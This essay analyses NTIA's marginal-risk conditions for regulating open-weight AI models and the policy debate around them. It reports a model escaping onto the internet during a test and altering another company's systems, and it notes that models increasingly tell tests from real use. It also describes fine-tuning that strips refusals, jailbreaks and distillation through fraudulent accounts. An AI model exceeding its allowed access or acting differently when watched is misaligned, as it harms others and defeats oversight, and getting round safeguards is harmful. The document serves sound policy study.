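# When a Risk Difference Counts: The Marginal-Risk Conditions for Regulating Open-Weight AI Models

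## What does releasing a model's weights change, and what is a marginal risk?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and people can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy, set out three conditions for which risks should count when a government considers special rules for open-weight models. Roughly, a risk counts only if it is greater with open-weight models than with closed ones, greater than with other technology or smaller models, and greater than with the open-weight models already available.

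The conditions appear in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) and rest on the idea of marginal risk. Knowing what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights helps explain why this idea is useful.

### What release changes

A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, and its weights are the numbers that determine what that output will be. Large models have billions of them. During training, the model processes an enormous number of examples, and a program adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to what the developer wants. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model without asking the developer. NTIA named three consequences of releasing the weights.

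Anyone can customise the model. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on new data, such as text in a language the developer neglected. Users can also store the weights as less precise numbers to save memory, remove some of them, or merge several models. These changes cost far less than training a model from scratch. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing cost of training Meta's Llama 2 models at around $6 million. By comparison, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, reports that Berkeley researchers spent about $100 making the chat model Koala by fine-tuning an earlier Llama model (CDT, 2024).

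Fine-tuning also strips out safeguards, such as a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. CDT describes an experiment in which researchers largely undid Llama 2's refusals by fine-tuning it on fewer than 100 harmful instructions and matching answers. The researchers got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, using the fine-tuning service that OpenAI offers its customers. CDT therefore doubted that removable safeguards are a key difference between open and closed models. NTIA accepted that people get around the safeguards of closed models, but held that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. NTIA's view seems better, because refusals are only one kind of safeguard. A company that runs its own model can also filter outputs and monitor customers' accounts, and fine-tuning the model through the company's service does not turn those safeguards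 off.

Publishing the weights removes those outer layers, because the developer can no longer control the model or see how it is used. CDT recounts two incidents from early 2024 in which closed developers could still respond to misuse. When people used a Microsoft image generator to make fake sexual pictures of Taylor Swift, Microsoft adjusted its filters. When someone used ElevenLabs' voice software to fake robocalls from Joe Biden, ElevenLabs blocked the user. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer has no central filter to adjust or account to block.

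Meta (2024), which publishes the Llama models and argued strongly for openness, conceded that problems in open models can be harder to fix because the developer cannot issue patches. It countered that wide scrutiny reveals flaws sooner, and cited dozens of bug reports, improvements and requests that followed the release of Llama 2. This scrutiny is useful, though much of the benefit goes to the next generation of models. A developer can publish a corrected version of the current model, but as CDT pointed out, a person who wants the dangerous ability has good reason to keep the uncorrected copy.

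The third consequence is that people can run the model on their own hardware or on rented machines. A hospital or a bank can use it without sending confidential records to the developer. CDT noted that one model of the time, Mistral 7B, was small enough to run on a laptop or even a phone. The same privacy also hides misuse, but the largest models need far more computing power than a laptop has. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese model developer. Companies that host models for others know which models they are running, so Kapoor and colleagues thought that developers might arrange some monitoring with them, though this would not cover copies on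 private machines.

### Why release is final, and why openness has degrees

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Websites that distribute models can delete their copies, which is a significant barrier for casual wrongdoers according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Deletion does little against a determined one, since anyone who has already downloaded the file can pass it on. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which no single party controls distribution, so deleting a website's copy could not stop the model from spreading. Even a limited release can become a general one, as when Meta offered the first LLaMA model only to researchers in early 2023 and the weights leaked online within weeks.

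A company that keeps its weights private can therefore still publish them later, but it cannot undo publication. This is awkward for regulators, because a rule on release has most of its effect before release, when nobody has yet seen what the public will do with the model. Permanence also helps research, because a published model stays available for checking earlier results. Developers of closed models regularly retire them, and Kapoor and colleagues observed that scientists then cannot repeat earlier experiments.

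Openness is also a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes seven levels of access to a model. At the first level, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the second, people can use it only through a particular application. At the third, programmers can reach it from their own software through an interface known as an API. At the fourth, customers can fine-tune it through such an interface, and the report places OpenAI's GPT-5 here. The fifth level covers models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1. The last two levels add the training data and code, with or without restrictions on use. Most models that the press calls "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers do not release the data and training code.

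Dividing models into open and closed misses some of this. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-5 gets some customisation, the first consequence of release, but OpenAI keeps the weights and can still see the traffic. Kapoor and colleagues called the division "reductive, but useful", and drew the line at the weights because developers give up exclusive control when they release them. NTIA drew the line in the same place.

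### What "marginal" means

These differences between open-weight and closed models do not yet show that open-weight models add danger. Kapoor and colleagues gave the example of a language model that provides accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. A person could find much the same information on the public internet.

They therefore proposed asking about marginal risk, which they defined as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. The word comes from economics, where the marginal cost of a product is the cost of making one more. In symbols:

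marginal risk = risk with the open-weight model − risk in the baseline

The marginal risk of a release depends on the baseline, which is the situation the release is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain kind of fraud succeeds 100 times a year in a world with web search and closed models, and would succeed 130 times a year after a particular open-weight model was released. The absolute risk is 130 frauds a year, and the marginal risk of the release is 30. If the baseline is instead a world with web search but no AI, where the fraud succeeds 60 times a year, the marginal risk is 70. Both figures are correct answers to different questions, and much of the later argument about open-weight models is about which question to ask.

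In everyday English "marginal" often means slight, and some readers thought the paper was calling the risks of open models low. Its authors replied that the term refers to a comparison, and that a marginal risk may be serious and deserves assessment in advance. Their two worked cases illustrate this. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that finds security holes automatically, since attackers had had such tools for decades and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Image editors had long made such pictures possible, but an open model lets someone with no skill produce them of a particular person, and users can easily get round any guardrail in it.

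It is also a mistake to conclude from a low marginal risk that the total risk is tolerable, since closed models and web search may together already pose plenty of danger.

NTIA adopted the concept and broadened it. Its definition covers the additional risks and benefits of widely available weights, and it is not limited to intentional misuse, so accidents can qualify. Including benefits fills a gap that Kapoor and colleagues had acknowledged. Their six-step assessment framework does not provide a way to weigh benefits against risks, and they warned that it could not settle a release decision by itself.

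### How the idea entered US policy

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.6 deals with models whose weights are widely available (Federal Register, 2023). In it, Biden recognised that publishing weights can help innovation a great deal, but can also endanger security, for example because people can strip out a model's safeguards. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report back with recommendations. NTIA, which is part of the department, did this work.

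The assignment covered only what the order calls dual-use foundation models. These models are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, and perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NTIA used a threshold of 10 billion parameters.

NTIA (2024) announced on 21 February 2024 that it wanted comments, and published the formal request, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), in the Federal Register on 26 February, with a deadline of 27 March. Kapoor and colleagues dated their paper 27 February, and it quickly became a common reference. Meta cited it in calling for a "marginal risk analysis" that compares open models with earlier technology and with closed models. CDT also cited it and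 added a comparison with small specialised models that are already widespread and nearly impossible to contain. The *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) asked that policy rest on clear evidence of marginal risk. Bommasani and others submitted the definition of marginal risk itself to the agency in a comment from Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research.

NTIA received 332 comments and reported that commenters generally agreed on the marginal-risk approach. In support it quoted 17 of them, including Microsoft, Mozilla, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on biological threats. The coalition is unusually broad, but its agreement is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, the commenters were not all independent of the paper. Its 25 authors included staff of Meta, GitHub and CDT, writing in their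 own names, and all three organisations then recommended its central idea. Second, commenters who used the term "marginal risk" wanted different things. Databricks, a data and AI company, had already concluded that the benefits outweigh the marginal risks and that developers should be free to publish even the most advanced weights. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group wanted federal agencies to carry out marginal-risk assessments and pay for research on them, which presumes that the answer is still unknown.

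NTIA (2024), published on 30 July 2024, advised the government to monitor the risks and not to restrict open weights for now. It found the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out in the future.

President Trump revoked the order behind the report on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than six months after the report came out. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that sets up a voluntary government review, before release, of advanced models chosen for their abilities in cyberattack and defence.

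The conditions had never been binding, so the revocation did not change their legal force. They were a way of reasoning about open weights, and the question they address has become more pressing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that by February 2026 the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. It still lists marginal risk as one approach for policymakers, but warns that small increases in risk can add up. In November 2026 Tse and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to decide what their framework should cover. They left out loss of human control over AI because, they argued, there is no substantial evidence that open release makes that danger worse than closed release does. They would add it if such evidence appeared.

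## What do the conditions require?

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) sets out the three conditions in about a page, and the same text appears on NTIA's web page *AI Model Weights*. A risk must meet all three conditions to count as marginal. The conditions also apply to benefits.

A harm must also pass a filter that comes before the conditions. NTIA assessed only harms and benefits that "could plausibly be affected by policy and regulatory measures". This is a low bar, because NTIA considered measures beyond rules on releasing weights, including better filters for fraudulent email, moderation on online platforms and limits on physical materials that a weapon-maker would need. A harm fails the filter only if no measure of any kind would plausibly reduce it. A rule on release could still be useless against a harm that passes. NTIA warned that if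 other countries able to build such models do not restrict them, the risks will persist whatever the United States does.

### Three comparisons

The first condition, called the difference condition, requires "a difference in magnitude" between dual-use foundation models with widely available weights and those without. Directly below it, NTIA added the shared-risk exclusion, which says that risks "arising equally" from both are not marginal.

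The exclusion restates the difference condition rather than making an exception to it. Under the difference condition, a risk is marginal only if its size differs between open-weight and closed models. The exclusion is the contrapositive, that a risk is not marginal if its size does not differ. The two are logically equivalent, so NTIA could have deleted the exclusion without changing which risks pass. Including it makes clear that even an enormous risk does not count if closed models pose it to the same extent, which a reader might otherwise miss.

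The second condition requires the risk to be greater for dual-use foundation models than for non-AI technologies, such as internet search engines, and than for AI models outside the legal definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters. NTIA had already raised the first two comparisons in its Federal Register request for comments, which asked how the risks of open-weight models compare with those of closed models and with those of "other types of software systems and information resources".

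This second comparison takes dual-use models as a class, open-weight and closed together, so it concerns how powerful the technology is, not who holds the weights. But parameter count is a poor guide to power. NTIA itself pointed out that Meta's Llama 3 8B, whose 8 billion parameters put it outside the definition, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. If small models learn to do something harmful as well as large ones can, the risk is no longer greater for large models. On a strict reading it then stops being marginal, even though small models are cheaper to run and put the ability within reach of more people. NTIA recognized the weakness of the parameter threshold and recommended that the government also look at other features, such as training data and tested abilities. It also discussed some smaller models in the report.

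The third condition compares future releases with past ones, counting only the risk that new open-weight models would bring "over and above" those already released. NTIA reasoned that a restriction works best on models that are not yet out, because a release cannot be undone. As a hypothetical example, if criminals could already carry out 48 frauds a year with released models and a planned model would raise this to 50, only the extra two would be a reason to hold that model back.

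NTIA then softened this condition, calling it "most relevant" to policies that restrict weights. But the agency also wrote of risks that "satisfy all three conditions", which leaves it unclear whether the third must always be met. If it must, harm done with models already in circulation never counts, even when the policy in question is support for victims, for whom the release date makes no difference. It seems more sensible to apply the third condition only when a government is deciding whether to restrict a release.

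### The difference in numbers

NTIA gave no formula, but the difference condition amounts to a subtraction:

D = R(open) − R(closed)

R(open) is the expected amount of a particular harm from open-weight dual-use models, and R(closed) is the expected amount of the same harm from closed ones. The risk meets the condition when the difference, D, is not zero. The expected amount depends on both how likely and how severe the harm is, which is how *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk. For instance, a one-in-ten chance of an accident with 100 victims gives an expected 10 victims.

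R must be the risk that remains after safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that traditional risk management distinguishes inherent risk, before any protective measures, from residual risk, after them. Releasing a model's weights doesn't change them. If R ignored safeguards, it would leave out the filters, monitoring and refusals that separate a closed model from an open-weight model of equal ability, and their risks would look much more similar than they are.

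Researchers already do this kind of subtraction with other baselines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk in a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. It notes that scenarios in which humans lose control of AI have no such baseline, because they cannot happen without AI. NTIA's comparison avoids this problem because a closed model could in principle escape control too. R(closed) therefore exists even for this harm, though it may be hard to estimate.

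The following figures are invented, and count victims per year.

| Harm | From closed models | From open-weight models | Total | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,010 | 2,010 | 10 |

C is far worse than B in total harm, and B is worse than A. Ranking them by D puts A first and C second and leaves out B. A government that ranked harms by D would start with A, which has the fewest victims.

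This is more reasonable than it sounds if the government only wants to know whether open weights need rules of their own. NTIA had that purpose, and it added that the risks of both open-weight and closed models should be managed. It would be a mistake to read a list of marginal risks as a list of the gravest dangers from AI, because harm B would not appear on it even though it has five times as many victims as harm A.

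Now suppose that closed-model developers let safeguards slip, and the number of people who suffer harm A from closed models rises from 10 to 30 a year. Open-weight models still have 30 victims a year, so total harm rises from 40 to 60, but D falls from 20 to zero and A no longer qualifies. If closed-model developers had instead prevented harm A completely, the total would have fallen to 30 and D would have risen to 30. One therefore needs both terms of the subtraction, not just D, to tell whether people have become safer, or even whether anything about open-weight models has changed.

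### How large must the difference be?

NTIA set no figure for how large a difference in risk must be. Any difference in magnitude meets the difference condition. The bar is higher for restricting future models, where NTIA thought it important to ask whether they would present "substantially greater" marginal risks or benefits than existing ones. It is higher still for government intervention in general, which NTIA would consider once marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits. A small difference therefore brings a risk into the analysis without justifying action, but how much counts as "substantially" is a matter of judgement.

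The judgement depends partly on whether harms are compared by ratio or by difference. Harm A is three times as great from open-weight models as from closed ones, and harm C only 1.01 times as great. A ranks above C on both measures. But a rare harm might have one victim a year from closed models and five from open-weight ones. Its ratio of five to one would be the highest of all, while its difference of four victims a year would rank below those of both A and C.

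Koessler and colleagues argue for comparing risks by subtraction, or in what they call absolute terms. (This absolute difference is distinct from absolute risk, which is the total.) If deaths from heart attacks and from shark attacks each rose by 5%, they point out, the first rise would be far worse because heart attacks kill so many more people. Subtraction seems right for policy, since it measures how many more people come to harm. NTIA's phrase "difference in magnitude" also suggests subtraction more than division, though the agency never said so.

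Ratios are still useful as evidence. An experiment might show that people complete a dangerous task three times as often with one model as with another, even if it doesn't show how many people would ever attempt it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that the absolute risk of catastrophes is hard to quantify because they are rare and the evidence is thin, but comparisons can still be informative. To turn "three times as often" into a number of victims, however, someone has to estimate the baseline.

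Subtraction is also unreliable in practice when both numbers are large. If each estimate for harm C could be wrong by 1%, the true D could be anywhere from about −10 to 30, so the data would not show which kind of model does more harm.

Other industries do set numerical limits on risk. Koessler and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. These examples show that an acceptable level of risk can be stated as a number, but they limit total risk, so a regulator could not simply use them as the smallest D that matters.

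NTIA left it to the government to develop such thresholds for each risk, and offered a template for a case in which AI helps someone make a weapon. The template has one scale for how much training the person would need and another for how easily they could buy the materials. Neither scale measures a difference between open-weight and closed models, so the template doesn't show how large D should be.

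### When closed models are worse

If a harm is greater from closed models than from open-weight ones, D is negative. Such a harm still meets the difference condition as written, because a difference in magnitude can be positive or negative. NTIA's second condition does specify a direction, because it uses the word "greater".

Two other passages support the opposite reading. NTIA defined marginal risks as the "additional" risks that widely available weights introduce, which requires a positive D. The report's executive summary is stricter and describes them as risks "unique to" open release. Read literally, that would exclude harm A, because closed models also cause some of it. But NTIA did not apply the word literally. It observed that fake sexual images of real people are not unique to open-weight models but still found that these models increase the marginal risk. The word "additional"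 best matches what the agency did.

In practice, NTIA counted a harm with a negative D as a benefit of openness. One example is algorithmic monoculture, in which many applications depend on one or a few models, so they may all fail together or all disadvantage the same groups of people. This danger grows if everyone relies on a few companies' closed models. NTIA listed the possible reduction in monoculture among the benefits of open weights, but cautioned that an open-weight model could create its own monoculture if enough people adopted it.

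It is correct to count an avoided harm as a benefit. But in the assessment, a harm that is worse from open-weight models then appears as a possible reason to restrict them. If a harm is worse from closed models, it appears as a reason to leave open-weight models alone, and the test doesn't make it a reason to regulate closed models. NTIA acknowledged that closed models "carry their own unique benefits and risks", but the president had asked for a report about open ones.

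### Risk per model, per user or for society

NTIA did not say whether R is the risk per conversation, per model or for society as a whole, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that open-weight and closed chatbots both give dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 100,000. The risk per conversation is equal, so D is zero. But if people hold 500 million conversations a year with closed chatbots and 50 million with open-weight ones, closed chatbots give dangerous advice 5,000 times and open-weight ones 500 times. For society as a whole, D is then −4,500. Dividing these totals by the number of models on each side would give a third result.

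The societal reading is better supported, because Kapoor and colleagues defined marginal risk as an increase in risk to society and NTIA took the idea from them. This reading also matters most for accidents. Williams and colleagues point out that harms such as bad health advice probably grow with the number of people exposed. They were writing about AI companies that might relax their safeguards because a competitor's model is already risky, but the point also applies to open release. A new open-weight model that is no more dangerous per conversation than its closed rivals still adds harm if it attracts people who would not otherwise have used a chatbot.

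This leads to a deeper ambiguity about what to compare. D as written above compares two sources of harm, but one could instead compare a world in which developers release open-weight models with one in which they do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does this when it defines marginal risk as the extent to which a release "counterfactually increases societal risk", meaning above what it would have been without the release.

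In Harm B, closed and open-weight models each have 100 victims a year, so D is zero and the harm is excluded. But D doesn't measure the effect of release, which depends on what wrongdoers who used open-weight models would have done without them. If all of them would have switched to closed models and succeeded just as often, there would still be 200 victims a year, and release adds none. If none would have switched, there would be 100 victims a year, and release adds 100.

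Williams and colleagues list several reasons to doubt that one risky model substitutes for another. Wrongdoers may not know that another model would help them, and switching may take effort. Someone who uses two models together may also achieve more than with either alone, in which case the combined risk is greater than the sum of the risks each model poses separately.

NTIA's text supports both readings. The difference condition compares models with other models, but the filter on what policy could affect fits the comparison of worlds better, because a rule on release can prevent only harm that would not have happened anyway. The comparison of worlds is the right one for a government deciding whether to restrict weights, so a zero difference between sources is weak evidence that a restriction would achieve nothing.

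### What counts as "equally"

Two quantities this messy will almost never be exactly equal, so the shared-risk exclusion would exclude almost nothing if it required exact equality. NTIA evidently meant something looser. For example, it judged that current open-weight models "may not substantially exacerbate" the problem of fake political videos and recordings, because people can already make them with closed models. This suggests that "equally" means something like "not substantially less or more", which again raises the question of how much is substantial.

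"Arising equally" could also refer to how a risk comes about rather than how large it is. Under the second condition, NTIA wrote of risks that "arise differently". A fraudster who wants a convincing email can fine-tune away an open-weight model's refusals, but with a closed model has to find a wording that gets past them (a jailbreak). If both methods worked equally well, the harm would be the same size but arise in different ways. The remedies would also differ, because the company behind the closed model can screen what people send to it. The difference condition is explicit about magnitude, so this fraud would not be marginal, though a policymaker choosing between remedies would still want to know about both methods.

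An open-weight and a closed model can also pose equal risks at release but unequal risks later. Suppose both have the same flaw. The company that hosts the closed model can fix it for every customer at once, but, as Tse and colleagues point out, an update to an open-weight model helps only those who choose to install it. NTIA did not specify a period over which to add up the harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business cycle, but warn that this would miss threats such as biological weapons, which may take several years to develop. A short period is especially misleading for open-weight models because their weights stay in circulation.

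Finally, Tse and colleagues do not distinguish between risks that evidence has shown to be equal and risks that nobody has shown to be unequal. They leave out systemic risks and loss of control because they lack substantial evidence of a difference. That is a workable rule for deciding what a framework should cover, but a lack of evidence does not establish that D is zero, and it is only weak evidence of that where there has been little research.

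### Benefits face the same test

A benefit, like a risk, counts only if it differs between open-weight and closed models. Both kinds of model can help a programmer write code, and to the extent that they do so equally well, this help is no reason to release weights. The privacy a hospital gains by running its own copy of a model counts, because the hospital needs the weights to run it.

The other two conditions apply as well, and the third could considerably weaken the case for openness. Under that condition, a decision to restrict a future release should count only the benefits it would add to those of the models already available. A small company that has built its product on a released model can keep using that model even if the next one is restricted. The total economic value of open-weight models therefore overstates what is at stake in a single release, as does the total harm from them.

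When risks and benefits are both measured as marginal, the requirement that the risks "substantially outweigh" the benefits favours release in a close case. NTIA offered no common unit for comparing the two. It asked how to weigh gains in safety research or cyber defence against the spread of sexual images of children, but did not answer. It concluded that models were changing too fast to tell whether the marginal risks of open weights exceeded the marginal benefits overall.

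## Why leave out a risk that open and closed models share?

NTIA wrote that considering marginal risk helps a government avoid restrictions on open-weight models that are "unduly stricter" than those on other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. A harm that open and closed models cause equally may well need a rule, but on this view it doesn't justify a rule that applies only to open models.

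### The case for the exclusion

A ban on publishing weights can prevent only harm that depends on publication. If scammers switch from a banned open-weight model to an equally good closed one, their victims lose as much money as before. The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* therefore urges policymakers to ask whether restricting one source of an ability controls the ability itself, or only determines who gets it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

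Kapoor and colleagues describe a case that shows why the comparison matters. In October 2023, MIT researchers studied what people could learn from open models about making pandemic pathogens, and concluded that governments should stop powerful weights from spreading. The researchers had not checked how much of the same information was on the web, so they could easily have mistaken the total risk for the risk that the models added. When RAND and OpenAI compared people using language models with people using only the web, they did not find that those with the models did significantly better. The models of that time were much weaker than today's, so these results can't be used to judge the current danger.

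Another argument is that it is unfair for the government to burden only one of two equally dangerous products, because the maker of the other gains an unearned advantage. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that closed-model companies stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones. It reported that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, saw a danger of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with many corporate signatories, argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many of the signatories sell open models or the chips and services that run them, so both sides have a commercial interest.

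The fairness argument doesn't quite match the rule it is meant to support, because NTIA's reason concerns the balance of benefits and risks, while the rule applies to one risk at a time. Two models could pose equal risks while one did far more good, and treating the less useful one more strictly would not obviously be unfair.

Defenders of the exclusion would address shared harms through rules for all models, or through rules against the harmful conduct itself. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The White House alleged that Moonshot had built K3 by using deceptive access to distill an Anthropic model, or train on its outputs, on an industrial scale. If so, Stout argues, the wrongs were the deception and the poor security at the point of access, and a ban on open weights would address neither. Companies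 that provide access to models can see accounts, payments and patterns of use, so they may be able to prevent such abuse more cheaply than anyone else.

NTIA cautioned that, although comparing risks is useful, the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. A developer therefore cannot cite a zero difference in risk as proof that its release is responsible. The agency also said that open and closed models may need different measures. However, no one is responsible for acting on NTIA's caveat.

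### When no general rule exists

Harm B from the previous section has 100 victims a year from each kind of model. Suppose that a ban on open release would prevent 40 of the 100 harms done with open-weight models, and the other 60 would happen with closed models instead. A good rule for all models might prevent more. But if the legislature will not pass one, a government that excludes shared risks would disregard a measure that would spare 40 people a year.

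This objection applies only to the reading of the difference condition that compares sources of harm. If we compare worlds instead, the 40 victims count. The principle that a rule on openness can remove only what openness adds is a reason to compare worlds. It doesn't support leaving out a harm merely because closed models cause as much of it.

Protecting the other 160 victims still requires a general rule. The Biden administration had at least a partial one in place when NTIA published its report. It required developers of powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. That requirement came from the same executive order as the report, and ended when President Trump revoked the order. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* notes that developers now rely on their own judgement when deciding whether to release weights, with no shared standards.

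If no general rule covers both open and closed models, that is a reason to make one, but it does not by itself justify restricting open models instead. Such a restriction achieves even less if wrongdoers can easily switch to unregulated closed models. Until someone makes the general rule, an assessment that finds the risk "not marginal" leaves the harm unaddressed.

A government can also regulate only closed models. According to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), the voluntary US review of powerful models apparently leaves out open-weight ones. If the review makes closed models safer, a risk that used to be equal becomes greater for open models than for closed ones, even though the open models have not changed. The exclusion for shared risks would then no longer apply to it.

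### Equal risk, unequal remedies

An open and a closed model can do the same amount of harm today, but their developers can have very different ways of reducing it, because a company that publishes weights has to do most of its protective work before release. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, gave this as the reason open-weight models potentially pose a higher risk. Even a letter Microsoft published in defence of open-weight models acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

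Someone who defends leaving out shared risks can reply that a careful risk estimate already accounts for remedies, so a flaw that lasts longer in open-weight copies is not a shared risk.

This reply works only for remedies that companies will use. Suppose a closed-model company never monitors its accounts, so its model is as useful to hackers as an open-weight one and poses an equal risk. A government could reduce the closed model's risk by ordering the company to monitor its customers, but the same order would be useless against the open-weight developer, which has no accounts to monitor. That developer would have to act before release, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data.

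Equal risk is therefore a poor reason for identical rules. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a ban on open weights but still expects them to need a different regulatory regime, which fits NTIA's remark that measures may differ. The exclusion is most sensibly read as a reason not to hold open models to a stricter standard for a shared risk, while allowing different ways of meeting the same standard.

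Checking whether an open-weight model meets the standard is harder because the check has to come before release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) says that holding a model back requires more confidence in evaluations than current methods can provide. Tse and colleagues add that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that a comparison made at release does not settle how much harm may follow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges that it is also unclear how well the available safeguards will work. A closed-model company faces the same doubts about testing, but it can still correct the problem after release if the test was wrong.

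In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), argues that this second chance isn't worth much. Krikorian thinks a company's power to revoke access comes from its contract with its customers, and the people Amodei fears were never customers.

Stout cites Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The company could detect these users and cut them off, although it seems to have been slow to do so, judging by the numbers. A speaker in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material. The charity has observed that offenders who generate such images prefer open models because they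 can run them offline, with little chance of moderation or detection. Offenders would have less reason to avoid closed models if the controls on them were worthless.

### Equal models, more users

Release can also raise total harm by attracting more users, even if each use is no more dangerous. According to a Mozilla report that Krikorian cites, open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about 4% of the money. Much of that work would presumably have gone to closed models otherwise, but some of it is probably done only because open models are so cheap.

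An open-weight developer could fairly object to a special rule on these grounds. A cheap car that is as safe as an expensive one still leads to more accidents if it lets more people drive, but governments normally respond with traffic laws for everybody rather than special rules for cheap cars. The extra drivers also get the benefits of driving. For accidents with AI, such as bad medical advice, the benefits and harms of wider use may grow roughly together, so a rule for all models seems right.

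Deliberate misuse is different because a scammer gains while someone else loses, and people who choose a model because nobody is monitoring them are not representative of the public. A test that finds two models equally helpful to a scammer is weak evidence of how many scammers each will attract, so equal scores are not enough to exclude this kind of harm.

### Duties that ignore the release decision

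MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks a company should have to reduce the significant and foreseeable risks of its model to acceptable levels, whether or not it publishes the weights. MacCarthy regards publication as a separate business decision, so the comparison between open and closed models would not affect whether a developer has this duty.

The main example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had misconfigured the test. It then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy thinks it would be senseless to exempt that version on those grounds from the testing that version 1.1 would face.

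NTIA could agree in principle, because the exclusion leaves shared risks to rules for all models, and MacCarthy is proposing such a rule. The conflict arises when people treat "no special rules for open models" as "no rules for open models". MacCarthy thinks this happened in 2026, when an industry campaign against banning open models also helped exclude them from the US review.

Amodei, whose company develops closed models, reaches a similar position. He argues that all sufficiently capable models should go through mandatory safety testing, and that we should use the tests to find out whether open models are riskier rather than assuming the answer in advance. NTIA used the difference in risk between open and closed models to decide which risks to consider, whereas Amodei would test the models first and learn of any difference from the results. The advantage of testing first is that nobody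 has to prove a difference before gathering evidence for it.

It is better to test an open-weight model with its refusals already removed, because a determined wrongdoer will use that version. This answers the common objection that testing is pointless because users can remove the model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a modified Chinese model how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies to the objection that people can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that the possibility of removal is no excuse for leaving safeguards out. That reply is only partly convincing, since a closed provider has other safeguards when refusals fail.

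Such a test would be harder for open-weight models to pass, which raises the opposite complaint. Iaso's blog post *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026) calls Anthropic's position on open-weight models effectively a ban. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) develops the complaint, arguing that closed developers can more easily comply with licensing, export controls and uncertain liability rules because they keep control of their models. Open developers lack that control and may be held responsible for what strangers do with their models. Exempting small models helps open developers only until their models exceed the threshold.

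Both sides appeal to equality. The exclusion protects open developers from unequal rules, while the complaint here is that equal rules can have unequal effects. Those effects seem justified when they reflect a real difference in the danger that remains after safeguards, but they are harder to justify when they come from vague liability or from paperwork designed for companies that host their own models. Kapoor and colleagues reasonably ask policymakers to assess how a proposed rule would affect open developers before adopting it.

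The AI Frontiers article and MacCarthy disagree less about testing than about what should happen after a bad result and how certain that result must be. The article accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a documented decision that considers foreseeable risks. It argues for restrictions only when a risk is unacceptable and cheaper measures cannot reduce it. MacCarthy wants to ban any dangerous model that fails its assessment.

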